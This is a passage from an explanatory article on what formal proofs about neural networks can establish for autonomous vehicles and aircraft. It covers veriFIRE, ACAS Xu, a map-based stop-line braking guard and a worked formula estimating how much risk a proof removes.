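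The 2022 paper contains the definitions but no completed proofs. The team had specified properties only for the network that makes the final decision, and planned to add properties for the rest of the system and improve the verification tools. Those other parts matter because the network that picks out suspicious spots might overlook a stronger fire, and the final network would then never receive it. veriFIRE is therefore good evidence that engineers and customers may want different properties from the ones standard tools check, but not that proving those properties makes the detector safer.

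### Three kinds of component

The value of a proof depends greatly on what kind of component it is about.

| Component | What a proof can cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small controller with a few measured inputs | All states in a defined range, together with the vehicle's motion | Errors in the measurements and in the model of the vehicle |
| Large image detector | Images from a camera model, for narrow ranges of position and light | Other scenes and errors in the camera model |
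| Simple guard around an unverified network | All combinations of speed and distance | Wrong sensor or map data, and hazards that the guard does not check |

Verification is most convincing for small controllers. The inputs of an ACAS Xu network are quantities such as the distance to another aircraft, so an engineer can state a dangerous situation directly and cover every case of it. Even so, the standard properties missed collisions that only an analysis of the closed loop found. A proof is therefore most useful when it includes the vehicle's motion.

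For a large image detector, the critics of verification currently have the stronger argument. The inputs are pixels, which have no individual meaning, the verification tools handle only small networks or narrow input ranges, and many of the errors they rule out would not have caused an accident. Verification can still find faults during development, and a proof for one important range, such as the last 40 metres before a runway, could be worth the effort.

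A guard for the stop-sign example needs no images at all. Suppose the car has a map of stop lines and knows its position along the road to within e metres. The guard starts braking as soon as the measured distance to the next line falls to

vt + v²/(2a) + e,

where t is the delay in the software and brakes and a is the deceleration. With the speed, delay and braking from the earlier sections and e = 2 metres, this is 41 metres, so the car still has at least the 39 metres it needs to stop. The proof is a few lines long and holds whatever the detector outputs. It holds even if somebody has knocked the sign over.

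But the guard depends on the map. Vassilev and colleagues mention temporary stop signs near construction zones and school buses, outdated maps, and errors in the car's estimated position. At a temporary sign, the guard does nothing and the car relies on its detector again.

### When a proof changes the estimated risk

Engineers can estimate the value of a proof by asking how many dangerous events per year it removes from their forecast:

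reduction = N × s × p × h × c.

For stop signs, N is the number of approaches per year, and s is the share of them that the proof covers. p is the engineers' estimate, before the proof, of the chance of an error on one of those covered approaches. h is the chance that such an error makes the car run the sign, and c is the engineers' confidence that the proof applies to the deployed system. The proof matters only if all five numbers are well above zero.

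For a proof about norm balls around photographs, s is low because hardly any real approach stays inside them. If the verifier analysed a different network from the one in the car, c is low. If extensive tests have already shown that the error is extremely rare, p is tiny and the proof adds little. In the Tempe crash, a proof that the system always detects some object would not have changed the outcome, because the sensors did detect the pedestrian.

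Suppose a fleet makes a million approaches a year and a proof covers 60% of them, mostly in good conditions. The engineers had estimated one error per 10,000 of these approaches, the guard catches 49 of every 50 errors, and c is 90%. The proof then removes

1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 1.1

events per year. If the detector fails on one in 1,000 of the other approaches, which include fog and low sun, these add 8 events per year that the proof does not touch. The forecast falls from 9.2 to 8.1. With a better guard that catches 99 of every 100 errors, it would fall to 4.6 without any proof about the detector.

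The guard catches nothing at temporary signs missing from the map, so h rises from 0.02 to as much as 1. This makes a proof that covers an approach to such a sign up to fifty times as valuable.
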